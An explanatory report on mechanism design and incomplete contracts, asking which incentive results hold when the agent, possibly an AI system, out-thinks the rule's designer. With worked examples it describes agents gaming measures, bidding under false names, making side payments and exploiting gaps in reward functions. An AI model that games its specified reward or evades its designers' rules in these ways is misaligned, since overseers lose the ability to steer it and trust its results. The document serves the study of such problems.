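# Mechanism design and incomplete contracts when the agent out-thinks the designer

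## What incentive theory assumes about the designer

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer doesn't, and who will serve her purpose only as far as it benefits them. The related principal-agent theory covers cases where one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for her. Governments have drawn on mechanism design to sell radio frequencies, and company boards have drawn on principal-agent theory to set executives' pay.

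Most results in mechanism design and incomplete contract theory assume that the designer knows fairly accurately what the agent can do, what it might want, and how it will choose. This is often a reasonable approximation between people, since the person who writes a rule and the person who reads it are about equally clever. It seems much less reliable if the agent is an AI system that understands the rule better than its author does. Only some of the results would still hold in that case, and working out which ones takes a few tools.

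### Private information and the price of honesty

Leonid Hurwicz, whose work from 1960 onwards founded the field, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). In an auction, the messages are bids, and the rule determines who gets the object and who pays what. The sale of a second-hand piano, the example in the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), also fits the definition. The buyer and seller each know what the piano is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and each has a reason to misstate their own value.

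Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize in economics with Hurwicz and Eric Maskin, analyzed a sale of this kind in his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each person's two possible values are equally likely, and only that person knows which is true. Economists call these values the person's possible types. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade if the buyer reports the higher one, and sets the price halfway between the two.

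That fails, even though it seems fair, because a seller can gain by lying. A seller who values the object at $0 and expects the buyer to be honest averages $30 if he tells the truth, selling for $10 half the time and for $50 the other half. If he claims to value it at $80, he sells only to the eager buyer, but at $90, and averages $45.

To repair the plan, the mediator has to satisfy two kinds of condition. An incentive constraint requires that each type expect to gain at least as much from honesty as from any lie. A participation constraint requires that nobody expect to lose by taking part. A mechanism that meets its incentive constraints is incentive-compatible. Myerson's best plan for this sale leaves the price at $50 when both sides report that they are eager to trade. When only one side is eager, the trade goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the reluctant side no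 profit. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 from either the truth or the lie. However, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both people does not happen, and no incentive-compatible plan can lower that figure.

So a designer can get the truth out of someone who knows more than she does, but she has to give something up, in this case some trades. She can work out the loss in advance, which will matter later.

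### Hidden action and agency rent

The principal lacks information and also cannot see what the agent does. Economists call the second problem moral hazard. Bengt Holmström studied the standard case in the late 1970s, in which an owner cannot observe her chief executive's actions in detail. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), his answer was to link the executive's pay to whatever relevant information the owner has. Myerson's lecture includes numbers for this problem too.

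A project costs $100 and returns $240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses his position succeeds a quarter of the time and pockets a hidden private benefit worth $30. The project is worth doing only if the manager is diligent, in which case it returns $120 on average.

Suppose the manager has no money of his own to put at stake, so the least he can earn is nothing. Let *w* be his pay if the project succeeds. Diligence earns him *w*/2 on average, and abuse earns him 30 + *w*/4. For diligence to be at least as good for him, *w* must be at least $120, which makes his expected pay at least $60. He would have taken the job for any positive amount. The excess over what he would have accepted is his agency rent. Here the rent is $60 and the expected surplus is only $20, so the project does not go ahead.

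The rent shrinks if the manager has something to lose. If he forfeits personal assets *A* on failure (less than $60 in this example), the pay he needs for success falls to 120 − *A* and the rent to 60 − *A*, and the investors break even once he stakes $40. A penalty that benefits nobody works less well. If the principal can threaten a penniless manager with one that costs him $60, a success payment of $60 is enough to keep him diligent and the rent disappears, but the investors still lose $10 on average because they must compensate him for the risk of being punished. They earn the full $20 only by dropping the participation constraint and forcing someone to manage under threat, which Myerson calls a terrible solution.

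### Why truthful bidding wins a second-price auction

Both calculations depend on odds and on guesses about the other party. A few mechanisms need neither. The best known is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a painting is worth $100 to one bidder. The table gives his profit from bidding too low, truthfully and too high, against four possible values of the highest rival bid.

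| Highest rival bid | He bids $90 | He bids $100 | He bids $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $95 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $105 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| $120 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

No other bid beats $100 in any row. With the low bid, he misses a bargain when the best rival offers $95, and with the high bid, he wins at a loss when the best rival offers $105. The same reasoning holds for other figures, because his bid settles only whether he wins, while somebody else's bid sets the price. He wants to win exactly when that price is below $100, and a bid of $100 wins in exactly those cases. Bidding his true value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other participants do.

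Nothing like this is available in a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid. A bidder who wins by bidding his true value earns nothing, so everyone bids below his value, by an amount that depends on what he thinks the others will do.

The second-price proof holds even if the designer knows neither the bidders' values nor their beliefs about one another. It does assume that each bidder knows what the object is worth to him and would not change his mind on learning what the others think. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) calls this setting rare in practice, and inappropriate wherever resale value is important. The table also covers only the choice of what to bid, so it leaves out other moves, such as paying the strongest rival to stay at home.

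### The revelation principle

A designer loses nothing by restricting herself to mechanisms in which honesty pays, even if other rules would lead people to bluff. Under the revelation principle, for any mechanism and any equilibrium of it (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only his own part), there is an incentive-compatible mechanism that produces the same outcomes from honest reports.

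The proof starts with the original mechanism and its equilibrium, including any lies, and adds a mediator. The mediator asks everyone for their true information, works out what each person would have reported in that equilibrium, feeds those reports into the original rules and carries out the result. Nobody can gain by deceiving the mediator, because anyone who could would also have gained by changing strategy in the original mechanism, which is impossible in an equilibrium. For example, the halfway-price plan has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. The equivalent honest plan ignores the seller's report and offers the buyer the object at $90, take it or leave it.

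From this result, Myerson can conclude that under any mediation plan, whether or not it leads people to be honest, the chance that the two meet and miss a beneficial sale is at least one in twelve. The result assumes that the mediator is trustworthy and hears each person separately. If the $0 seller in the repaired plan learned that the buyer had already admitted to $100, he would expect $66.67 from lying and $50 from honesty, so he would lie and the plan would fail. The result also assumes that everyone plays an equilibrium, and the honest equilibrium may not be the only one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in its 2007 survey that a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have bad ones, and participants might end up in one of them.

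Incentive theory also assumes that the designer's list of types, reports and actions is complete. She needs a complete list to write down one inequality for every possible lie and check them all. If she can do that, she does not have to guess how cunning the agent's lies will be.

### What has to be on the designer's list

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, before looking for the best mechanism, a researcher must determine which mechanisms are feasible and then choose a criterion for predicting how participants will behave. These steps require four pieces of knowledge, and small changes to Myerson's examples show how much each one matters.

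The designer has to know the action set, meaning everything the agent can do. The $120 payment is right for a manager whose only alternative to diligence is an abuse worth $30 to him. If he can also commit a second abuse, worth $40 to him and just as bad for the project, diligence still earns him $60 but the new abuse earns him $70, so he chooses the abuse. The investors then lose $70 on average.

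The designer has to know the possible types. A seller who valued the object at $90 could not report that value to Myerson's mediator, who never offers more than $80 to a seller claiming the higher permitted value. The sale would fail even if the buyer valued the object at $100.

The designer has to know how the measured outcome relates to the one she values. In the example they are the same, because the contract rewards the $240 that the investors want. Suppose the manager can get one in three failures recorded as a success. Using this trick, he earns $80 if he is diligent and $90 if he chooses the original $30 abuse.

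The fourth assumption is about how the agent reasons. Myerson's traders maximise their expected profit and calculate it correctly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, caution against concluding that AI systems fit this assumption better than people do just because developers build them by optimisation. They compare the reward that a developer specifies to a contract that inevitably leaves things out, and infer that even if AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. They also find the evidence on AI agents' beliefs and preferences too thin to settle the matter, and warn that findings about one generation of models might not hold for the next.

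### Four ways to be ahead of the designer

An agent can have the better of a designer in several ways, and it would be a mistake to lump them together under "smarter".

The agent may simply have more information than the designer. For example, a monopolist knows its production costs, while the regulator doesn't but is aware that this is the information she lacks. Standard theory was built for this case. In 1982, David Baron and Myerson derived the best regulatory scheme for it, which trades off the rent the firm keeps against the output the regulator wants to encourage.

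The agent may calculate better than the designer. For example, a supermarket lets customers combine the discount offers in a leaflet, but doesn't work out what every combination would come to. One customer finds a combination that cuts the price of a full trolley to almost nothing.

The agent may be aware of more actions than the designer. For example, an employer pays a bonus for ten thousand steps a day on a pedometer, and an employee clips the pedometer to his dog. The employer had never thought of this, which is different from thinking of it and judging it unlikely. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, also distinguish between lacking information and lacking the conception, and they allow that the designer may lack the conception.

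The agent may also know better than the designer how the measure responds to his actions. A teacher knows that her pupils can revise any chapter they like, but a pupil who has been through ten years of past papers also knows which chapters bring in most of the marks.

From here on, "out-thinks the designer" means that the agent calculates better, is aware of more actions, or knows the measure better. It does not include having more information, though the boundary is somewhat blurry. A principal who suspects that her manager has a $40 abuse available can assign it a probability, and she then faces an ordinary problem of private information: she can pay $160 for success and be safe, or pay $120 and risk the abuse. If she has never thought of the abuse, she does not know that she has this choice. Real cases also mix the three advantages. The man with the dog, for example, evidently knew something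 about what makes a pedometer count.

All of the examples assume that someone can enforce the payments and penalties. An auctioneer enforces the bids, and Myerson's investors can seize the manager's assets. This report does the same throughout, so the agent cannot empty the account, ignore the fine or capture the court. That is a generous assumption for a very capable AI system, and many people would dispute it. Making it isolates the question of whether payments and penalties applied exactly as the rule provides still steer the agent towards what the designer wanted.

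## Truth-telling mechanisms when the agent calculates better than the designer

In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, so a bidder gains nothing from predicting rivals' bids, even to the cent. The designer therefore loses nothing by facing a bidder much cleverer than herself. Other incentive-compatible mechanisms work only if the designer has reasoned at least as well as the agent about something, such as the odds of an event or which of a billion allocations is best, so an agent who calculates better than the designer can beat them.

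### Paying each agent for the good he does the others

The second-price auction is the simplest case of VCG, a scheme that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. Every agent reports what each possible outcome is worth to him, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then pays each agent the total value that the others reported for that outcome, plus or minus an amount that his own report cannot affect.

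An agent's own value plus this payment equals the total value for everybody, taking the others' reports as true. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise that total, so no lie can do better. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, describe VCG and a slightly wider family of weighted versions as the only general method known for making honesty a dominant strategy.

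Clarke's version sets the fixed amount so that each agent pays for the harm he causes the others by taking part. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two goods, which could be a northern and a southern radio licence. One bidder wants only the northern licence and values it at $7. Another wants only the southern one, also at $7. A third has no use for a single licence but would pay $12 for the pair. The mechanism gives the licences to the first two because their combined value of $14 is more than $12. Without the northern bidder, the others would have had $12 of value, and with him they have $7, so he pays $5. The southern bidder also pays $5, by the same calculation.

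The proof covers every report the others could make, whether foolish or brilliant. An agent doesn't need to be clever to find his best reply, because the designer has already found it for him. She may not have to give anything up for this security. Alexey Kushnir shows that, in the settings he studies, any mechanism in which honesty is an agent's best choice on average, given the agents' beliefs, has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives every type the same expected gain and produces at least as much total surplus.

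### Moves outside the game

All this holds for a closed game, in which agents can only send reports and care only about what they receive and pay. Agents can violate these conditions in at least three ways.

A bidder can make a side payment to keep a rival out of the auction. Suppose two bidders value a painting at $100 and $95, and nobody else would pay more than $40. The first expects to win at $95. If he pays the second $20 not to bid, he wins at $40 and is $35 better off. Bidders in real auctions have made similar arrangements.

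A bidder can also bid under several names. Yokoo and colleagues treat this as a very restricted form of collusion that is easier than the usual kind, because a second e-mail address costs almost nothing. Suppose one bidder values each licence at $7 and the pair at $14, and his only rival is the one who would pay $12 for the pair. Under his own name he wins both and pays $12. If he registers twice and bids $7 for a different licence under each name, the bids match those of the three bidders in the earlier example, and the mechanism charges each name $5. He pays $10 in total, saving $2.

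A better payment rule would not fix this. Yokoo and colleagues prove that once false names are possible, no auction for combinations of goods can both make honesty under a single name a dominant strategy and always give the goods to the people who value them most. The proof works with the same numbers:

- With the three separate bidders, an efficient auction would still have to give the northern bidder his licence if he valued it at $5.01, because $5.01 + $7 is more than $12. It therefore cannot charge him more than $5.01 even if his value is $7, since he could claim the lower value. The same goes for the southern bidder.
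- A single bidder who values each licence at $7 can pose as both of them, so the auction cannot charge him more than $10.02 for the pair.
- A bidder who values each licence at $5.50 ought to lose to the $12 rival. But if he claims to value each at $7, he gets a pair worth $11 to him for at most $10.02. He lies, and the licences go to the wrong person.

VCG resists false names whenever a newcomer adds less to the total surplus when more bidders are already there. This condition holds, for instance, in a sale of identical units where nobody values an extra unit more than the one before. The condition fails in the example because the $12 bidder wants the licences only as a pair. The revelation principle still holds, but only if a bidder's private information includes the list of names he can use, and a designer who has not thought of false names will not ask for that list.

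The third opening arises when a bidder has an interest outside the auction. Yokoo and colleagues make the usual assumption that a bidder cares only about his own goods and his own payment. Suppose instead that he will face the same rival at another sale tomorrow. If he values today's painting at $100 and can predict that the rival will bid $150, he can bid $149 at no cost, and the rival will have $49 less to spend tomorrow. Predicting the rival's bid would gain him nothing if he cared only about today's auction, but here it helps him, and an agent who predicts better gains more.

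### Mechanisms tuned to the designer's beliefs

The designer can often earn more if she builds her beliefs about the agents into the rules. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, found conditions under which a seller who does this earns as much on average as if she knew what each bidder was willing to pay, so the bidders gain nothing from their private information.

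She does it with side bets. Suppose a buyer values an object at either $20 or $100, and that a similar object will sell elsewhere next week at a low or a high price. The $20 buyer expects a low price with probability 3/4, and the $100 buyer expects a high price with probability 3/4. The seller hands over the object in every case and sets these payments:

| Buyer's report | Low price next week | High price next week |
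|---|---|---|
| $20 | buyer receives $20 | buyer pays $140 |
| $100 | buyer pays $100 | buyer pays $100 |

An honest $20 buyer pays $20 on average, because he receives $20 three quarters of the time and pays $140 the rest of the time. If the $100 buyer claims to be a $20 buyer, he faces less favourable odds and pays $100 on average, so he gains nothing by lying, and with a slightly larger bet he would lose. Both types take part and the seller collects the full value from each, whereas Myerson's mediator had to give up some trades to get the truth.

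With more than two types, the same method works if no type's odds are a weighted average of the other types' odds. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) state in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* that almost every set of beliefs meets this condition, as long as the signal can take at least as many values as there are types. They find this unrealistic because it implies that private information is nearly always worthless to the person who has it. Theorists also dispute whether almost every set of beliefs meets the condition. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, attribute the result to a restriction on the family of beliefs the theory allows, while others defend it using a different mathematical definition of "typical".

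The more practical problem is that the seller has to get the odds right. If the $20 buyer expects a high price with probability 0.30 rather than 0.25, the deal costs him $28 on average and he walks away. If the $100 buyer expects a high price with probability 0.70 rather than 0.75, he can claim to be a $20 buyer and pay only $92. The bets also grow as the two types' odds get closer. Arya and colleagues (2009) point out in *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts* that the payments go to plus or minus infinity as the correlation goes to zero. In the example, if each type's odds were 51 to 49 instead of 3 to 1, the side bet would have to pay the $20 buyer $1,960 in one case and cost him $2,040 in the other. An error of one percentage point would then change his expected payment by $40, twice what the object is worth to him.

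An agent who forecasts better than the designer allowed for does even more damage. Suppose the buyer in the original table knows next week's price in advance. The $20 buyer takes part only if the price will be low, in which case he gets the object and $20 in cash. The $100 buyer claims to be a $20 buyer when the price will be low and tells the truth otherwise. Each makes $30 on average, and the seller loses an average of $15 on each $20 buyer. If she had posted a price instead, knowing next week's price would not have helped either buyer.

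In *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2015) let several valuations share the same odds, as might happen if the seller is unsure what a buyer believes. Her bets can still separate groups with different odds, but within a group she can do no better than a take-it-or-leave-it price. In their simulations, the best achievable revenue fell quickly towards that of a plain reserve price as the groups grew, and they suggest that this helps explain why hardly anyone uses the mechanism. Lopomo and colleagues reach the milder conclusion that if the designer knows only that each type's beliefs lie within some range, full extraction survives when the ranges are small but fails when they are large. When the ranges overlap enough, she may have to offer everyone the same contract.

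*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a modest number of samples from the true distribution can replace exact knowledge of it. That result shifts more of the blame to two other assumptions, that bidders are indifferent to risk and that they know the same distribution exactly. The second assumption is a problem here because the seller can learn from samples how often each price follows each type of buyer, but not what a particular buyer has worked out about next week. *Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications* (2021) raises a similar difficulty. When bidders draw mistaken conclusions from past data, the designer would need to know exactly how they form their beliefs, and probably doesn't.

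Full extraction also depends on people accepting large losses after the fact. The $20 buyer in the table pays $140 a quarter of the time. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general if no bidder may end up worse off than if he had stayed away.

### The Wilson doctrine and robust mechanism design

The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would become useful in practice only as it assumed less common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Economists drew from this the Wilson doctrine, a rule of thumb that the rules of a mechanism should not depend on the designer's detailed knowledge of what the agents believe. A second-price auction satisfies the doctrine, unlike the side bets above.

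Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, turned the doctrine into a mathematical question. They allowed agents a much wider range of beliefs about one another and asked what a designer can achieve if her mechanism has to work for all those beliefs. One way to meet this requirement is ex post implementation, which makes honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others' types, provided the others are honest too. This is slightly weaker than making honesty a dominant strategy, which requires it to be the best choice even when others lie, but the two conditions coincide when each agent knows his own value.

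Bergemann and Morris show that, in a broad class of settings, anything a designer can achieve whatever the agents believe can also be achieved through ex post implementation. She therefore gains nothing in these settings by looking for a mechanism that works for all beliefs but makes each agent's honesty depend on his own. The class includes every case where she wants one particular outcome for each combination of types, and every case where agents value money in the ordinary way and she can set payments freely. The equivalence can fail if the payments have to balance. A designer who expects agents to out-think her about beliefs can usually restrict herself to rules that do not depend on them.

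The designer can still use imprecise estimates of the bidders' values. *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms* (Albert, Conitzer and Stone, 2017) describes a class of mechanisms that use such estimates, are guaranteed to do at least as well as ex post mechanisms, and often do better.

These mechanisms protect the designer against mistakes about beliefs, but she still needs a complete list of outcomes. However, Pram and Schipper have extended VCG to cases where she starts without one.

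### When the designer cannot find the best outcome

VCG makes honesty a dominant strategy only if the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. With thirty licences and five bidders, there are about 10²¹ ways to allocate them. Finding the best one is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. A designer might therefore use a heuristic, a procedure that usually finds a good outcome, and keep the VCG payment formula. Nisan and Ronen showed that this generally destroys the incentive to be honest.

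Suppose there are two possible outcomes, A and B. Agent 1 values A at 10 and B at 0. The others together value A at 0 and B at 15. B has the higher total value, but the designer's heuristic picks A when everyone reports honestly. Under a Groves payment with the fixed amount set to zero, agent 1 receives the total value the others report for the chosen outcome.

| Outcome | Agent 1's own value | Payment to agent 1 | Agent 1's total |
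|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 15 | 15 |

If agent 1 can see that reporting a value of 0 for A would make the heuristic choose B, he tells that lie and gains 5. Total welfare rises from 10 to 15, so the payment formula has given him an incentive to correct the designer's mistake.

Such lies are less helpful once several people tell them. In Nisan and Ronen's example, a bad auction algorithm awards the object to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the object at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If they all bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice can win by bidding just below Bob, which improves the outcome. But then Bob wants to bid just below Alice, and they keep undercutting each other. The payments reward Bob for raising the total *reported* value, which is now wrong because Alice's report is false. Nobody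 has a dominant strategy, so the result depends on what each bidder believes about the others and how sophisticated they are. Even Carol may win.

For auctions of combinations of goods, Nisan and Ronen prove that a heuristic with VCG payments keeps bidders honest essentially only if it fixes a shorter list of outcomes in advance and searches that list perfectly. For example, the designer could always sell all the licences as one bundle to whoever values the bundle most. This rule is easy to compute and keeps everyone honest, but in the first licence example it gives the pair to the $12 bidder and loses $2 of value. Any such shortcut also fails, in some cases, to give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

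The result is harsher in problems where the designer buys services at the lowest total cost, such as routing a film through a network of privately owned links. A truthful mechanism of this kind either always finds the cheapest network or sometimes picks one that is arbitrarily bad. If it misses the cheapest network in one case, it must keep missing it as the costs of all the links outside that network rise, one owner at a time. Otherwise, the owner whose higher costs made the algorithm switch would have had a reason to exaggerate his costs before they rose. The mechanism therefore keeps choosing an alternative, however expensive the alternatives become.

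### Letting the agent appeal

Nisan and Ronen's remedy, the second-chance mechanism, uses the agents' better calculation. The designer publishes her algorithm and a time limit. Each agent submits his valuation together with an appeal, a small program that takes everyone's reports and proposes different inputs for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on every proposed alternative, and keeps the outcome with the highest total value according to the original reports. It then applies the VCG payment formula to that outcome.

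In the example, agent 1 honestly reports that A is worth 10 to him, and appeals by asking the mechanism to rerun the algorithm with his value for A set to 0. The algorithm returns B, the mechanism chooses B because 15 is more than 10, and agent 1 gets the same 15 that he would have got by lying. If the change had made things worse, the mechanism would have discarded it, so the appeal is safer for him than the lie. If all the agents are honest, the outcome is at least as good as the one the designer would have found by herself.

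Nisan and Ronen claim that honesty here satisfies what they call feasible dominance, a weaker condition than dominance. An action is feasibly dominant if the agent is not aware of any situation in which another action would serve him better. They prove that an honest action with this property exists for an agent who studies only the published algorithm, as long as the time limit on appeals is long enough for the calculations he can do himself.

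These conditions matter if the agent is very capable. An agent who can predict the other agents' appeals might find a lie that makes those appeals work better. An agent who can calculate far more than the time limit allows might know of a useful lie that he cannot fit into his appeal. With no time limit, submitting the best possible appeal would be a dominant strategy, but the designer would have to run whatever program she received for as long as it took. Nisan and Ronen also say that nobody had tested the method and that experiments should check whether people are honest under it. The method also inherits VCG's weakness to false names and side payments.

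### Rules protected only by the difficulty of cheating

A principal can benefit from an agent who calculates better, because a contract that makes the right action only just worthwhile can fail if the agent makes a small mistake. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a principal has to give up to guard against such mistakes. It puts rewards and costs on a scale from 0 to 1 and lets the agent choose any action within δ of his best one. The principal can then lose up to 2√δ − δ compared with her best contract for a perfect optimiser, or 0.19 if δ is 0.01.

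Some voting rules are safe only while voters cannot work out how to cheat. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates, involves no chance and does not simply follow one voter, then somebody will sometimes gain from a dishonest ballot. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested choosing a rule under which a dishonest ballot that helps a voter exists but is hard to find. They described one where counting the votes is easy, but deciding whether a voter can elect his favourite by misreporting is NP-complete.

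This is much weaker protection than a dominant-strategy proof. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and Nisan and Ronen point out that manipulation may still be easy in typical ones. The protection also requires many candidates. With five candidates there are only 120 possible rankings, so a voter who knows how the others will vote can try them all.

Later work on average cases made the protection look weaker still. In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied three-candidate elections in which voters' opinions are random. They showed that under any rule that treats the candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship, replacing a voter's ballot with a random one helps that voter with a probability that does not shrink very fast as the electorate grows. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended the result to more candidates. Real opinions are not random,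 and in a large election the probability could still be small. But a voter with a fast computer and a good forecast of the other ballots can test many false ballots before voting, and needs only one that works in that election.

Computer scientists have proposed the same kind of protection for auctions. For instance, manipulating a VCG auction with false names is NP-hard in general, although a bidder could work out the $2 saving in the two-licence example by hand.

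## Incomplete contracts and the right to decide what was left out

An auctioneer lists the possible outcomes before anyone bids, but most people who sign contracts have no such list. They agree on a price and a delivery date, then something happens that the contract doesn't mention, and somebody has to decide what to do. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what happens in every circumstance that may matter. Their main proposal for handling these gaps is to settle in advance who will decide. This looks attractive for a principal who expects the agent to out-think her, because she doesn't have to anticipate what will happen. How much it helps her depends on whether she can tell a good decision from a bad one when the time comes.

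### Why contracts have gaps

A contract can leave out a circumstance because it is unforeseen, indescribable or unverifiable. A publisher who orders five thousand copies of a book may not have thought of a film that doubles demand. She may know that the paper should feel right but be unable to describe it in words a stranger could apply. Or she and the printer may both know that he rushed the binding, though neither could prove it in court. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this example and argues that the reward functions of AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons.

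### Hold-up and ownership

A gap in a contract can discourage investment long before the gap matters, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose a printer can spend $6,000 adapting his press to one publisher's unusual page format. The adaptation is useless for other customers, but it will let the two of them earn $10,000 on a future job that neither can describe yet. When the job arrives, the printer has already spent the $6,000, and the publisher can refuse to go ahead unless she gets a good share. If they split the $10,000 equally, the printer gets $5,000 and loses $1,000 overall. Because he expects this, he doesn't adapt the press, and the pair miss a net gain of $4,000.

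Now suppose the printer owns the rights to the books and can produce and sell the future job without the publisher. He keeps the whole $10,000, so he makes the investment.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on this idea, and Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory further in 1990. In this theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control right over it, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If the contract has no provision for a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. Grossman and Hart also give the example of a power station beside a coal mine. The station's boiler might turn out to be sensitive to any of many impurities in the coal. Instead of negotiating a separate right for each impurity, the station's owner can buy the mine, wait to see which one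 causes trouble, and order the miners to dig elsewhere.

Ownership can make an investment worthwhile even if the owner can't earn its full value alone. In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties renegotiate once they know what the job is, and split equally whatever they gain over having no deal. Suppose the printer could use the rights to earn $4,000 by himself after adapting the press. A deal adds $6,000, of which he gets half, so he ends up with $7,000 and the investment is worth making. Any amount above $2,000 that he could earn alone would be enough, provided that he could earn it only if he invested. The two always agree on the best available job, whoever owns what, but ownership affects how they divide the proceeds and therefore who is willing to invest.

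Ownership can therefore also discourage the other party from investing. Suppose the publisher could spend $3,000 on finding readers, which would add $8,000 to the pair's earnings. Under an equal split she gets $4,000 of this, so she spends the money. If the printer owns the rights and keeps everything, she gets nothing and doesn't spend it. The pair gain $4,000 from the press but lose the $5,000 net gain from finding readers, so the equal split would have been better for them. Grossman and Hart conclude that if a decision hardly affects one party, the other should control it. If both care about it, some investment will usually suffer under any form of ownership.

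### Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem

Oddly, the printer in this story can't describe the future job but knows it will bring in $10,000, and he works out from this whether to adapt the press. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people who can calculate their possible payoffs don't need to describe the events behind them. They can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

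A two-line contract is enough for the printer and the publisher. The printer later names a job, and the publisher either accepts it and pays $9,900 or refuses it and pays nothing. She will accept a job worth $10,000 to her and refuse a worthless one, so he names the right job. Because he can count on the $9,900, he adapts the press, even though nobody described the job beforehand and no asset changed hands. If this seems too generous to the printer, he can pay her something when they sign.

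The contract needs more provisions if the payoffs are uncertain. Suppose a special edition will be worth either $14,000 or $20,000 to the publisher, and the contract sets a higher price if it is worth $20,000. Both parties will learn the value, but neither will be able to prove it in court, so the publisher will be tempted to claim $14,000 even if the true value is $20,000.

In Maskin and Tirole's mechanism, one party, here the publisher, announces everything the two could now do and what each option is worth to each of them. If the printer accepts the announcement, they carry out what the contract prescribes for those payoffs. If he challenges it, the publisher pays him a large fine, say $30,000, and the next step depends on what he disputes.

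- He can point to an option that she left out, or to one on her list that is impossible. A court can check this, and if he is right, the trade is off.
- He can dispute the value she claims for herself. He then offers her a choice, for instance between receiving the special edition free and receiving $18,000 in cash. If the edition were worth $14,000 to her, she would take the cash. If it is worth $20,000, she takes the edition and gives herself away. When she takes the cash, the challenge fails and the printer has to pay $60,000 to an outsider.
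- He can dispute the value she claims for him. He gives up the $30,000 and states his own figure, which she can test by offering him a choice of the same kind.

The publisher has already paid the fine when she chooses between the edition and the cash, so she has no reason to pick the one she likes less. A lie costs her $30,000, and a false challenge costs the printer a net $30,000. In equilibrium she tells the truth, he accepts, and nobody pays a fine. Maskin and Tirole also describe a shorter version in which she proposes one option, and the full procedure starts only if he rejects it and pays a small fee.

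Their irrelevance theorem states that parties who can commit not to renegotiate can reach the same payoffs as under a complete contract, even if they cannot describe events in advance.

The theorem requires welfare-neutrality, a condition that matters a lot for principal-agent theory. The contract must not need to distinguish between two situations in which the parties have the same preferences over the remaining options. Maskin and Tirole show how this can fail with a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works hard and red if he shirks, although nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentions colour can pay him for blue widgets and spare him all risk. If nobody foresaw the colours, the contract can't rely on the parties to report them later, because by then colour doesn't affect what anyone wants. It has to reward quality instead, which depends partly on luck. The designer therefore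 has to list a measure of hidden effort from the start, even if everything else can wait.

Maskin and Tirole accept that real contracts have gaps, but they object to explaining those gaps by the cost of foreseeing or describing events while assuming that the parties calculate their payoffs perfectly. Grossman and Hart had noticed this tension in a footnote, where they suppose that a manager can think about his benefits in the abstract, but that listing the relevant activities for every possible state of the world would cost too much. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties don't need this list, and that a better theory would start by assuming that people's reasoning is limited.

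### Renegotiation, complexity and small doubts

Under the two-line contract, the publisher can refuse the right job once the printer has named it, pay nothing, and then offer him $5,000 to do it anyway. He has no other use for the adapted press, so he probably agrees, which brings back the hold-up problem.

The longer mechanism fails in a similar way. It relies on the printer paying an outsider $60,000 if his challenge fails, but he and the publisher could cancel the contract and split that money instead. The publisher then has a reason to take the $18,000 in cash even though the edition is worth $20,000 to her. Taking the cash makes the challenge fail, and a tenth of the $60,000 would more than cover the $2,000 she gives up. A printer who expects this won't challenge her lie.

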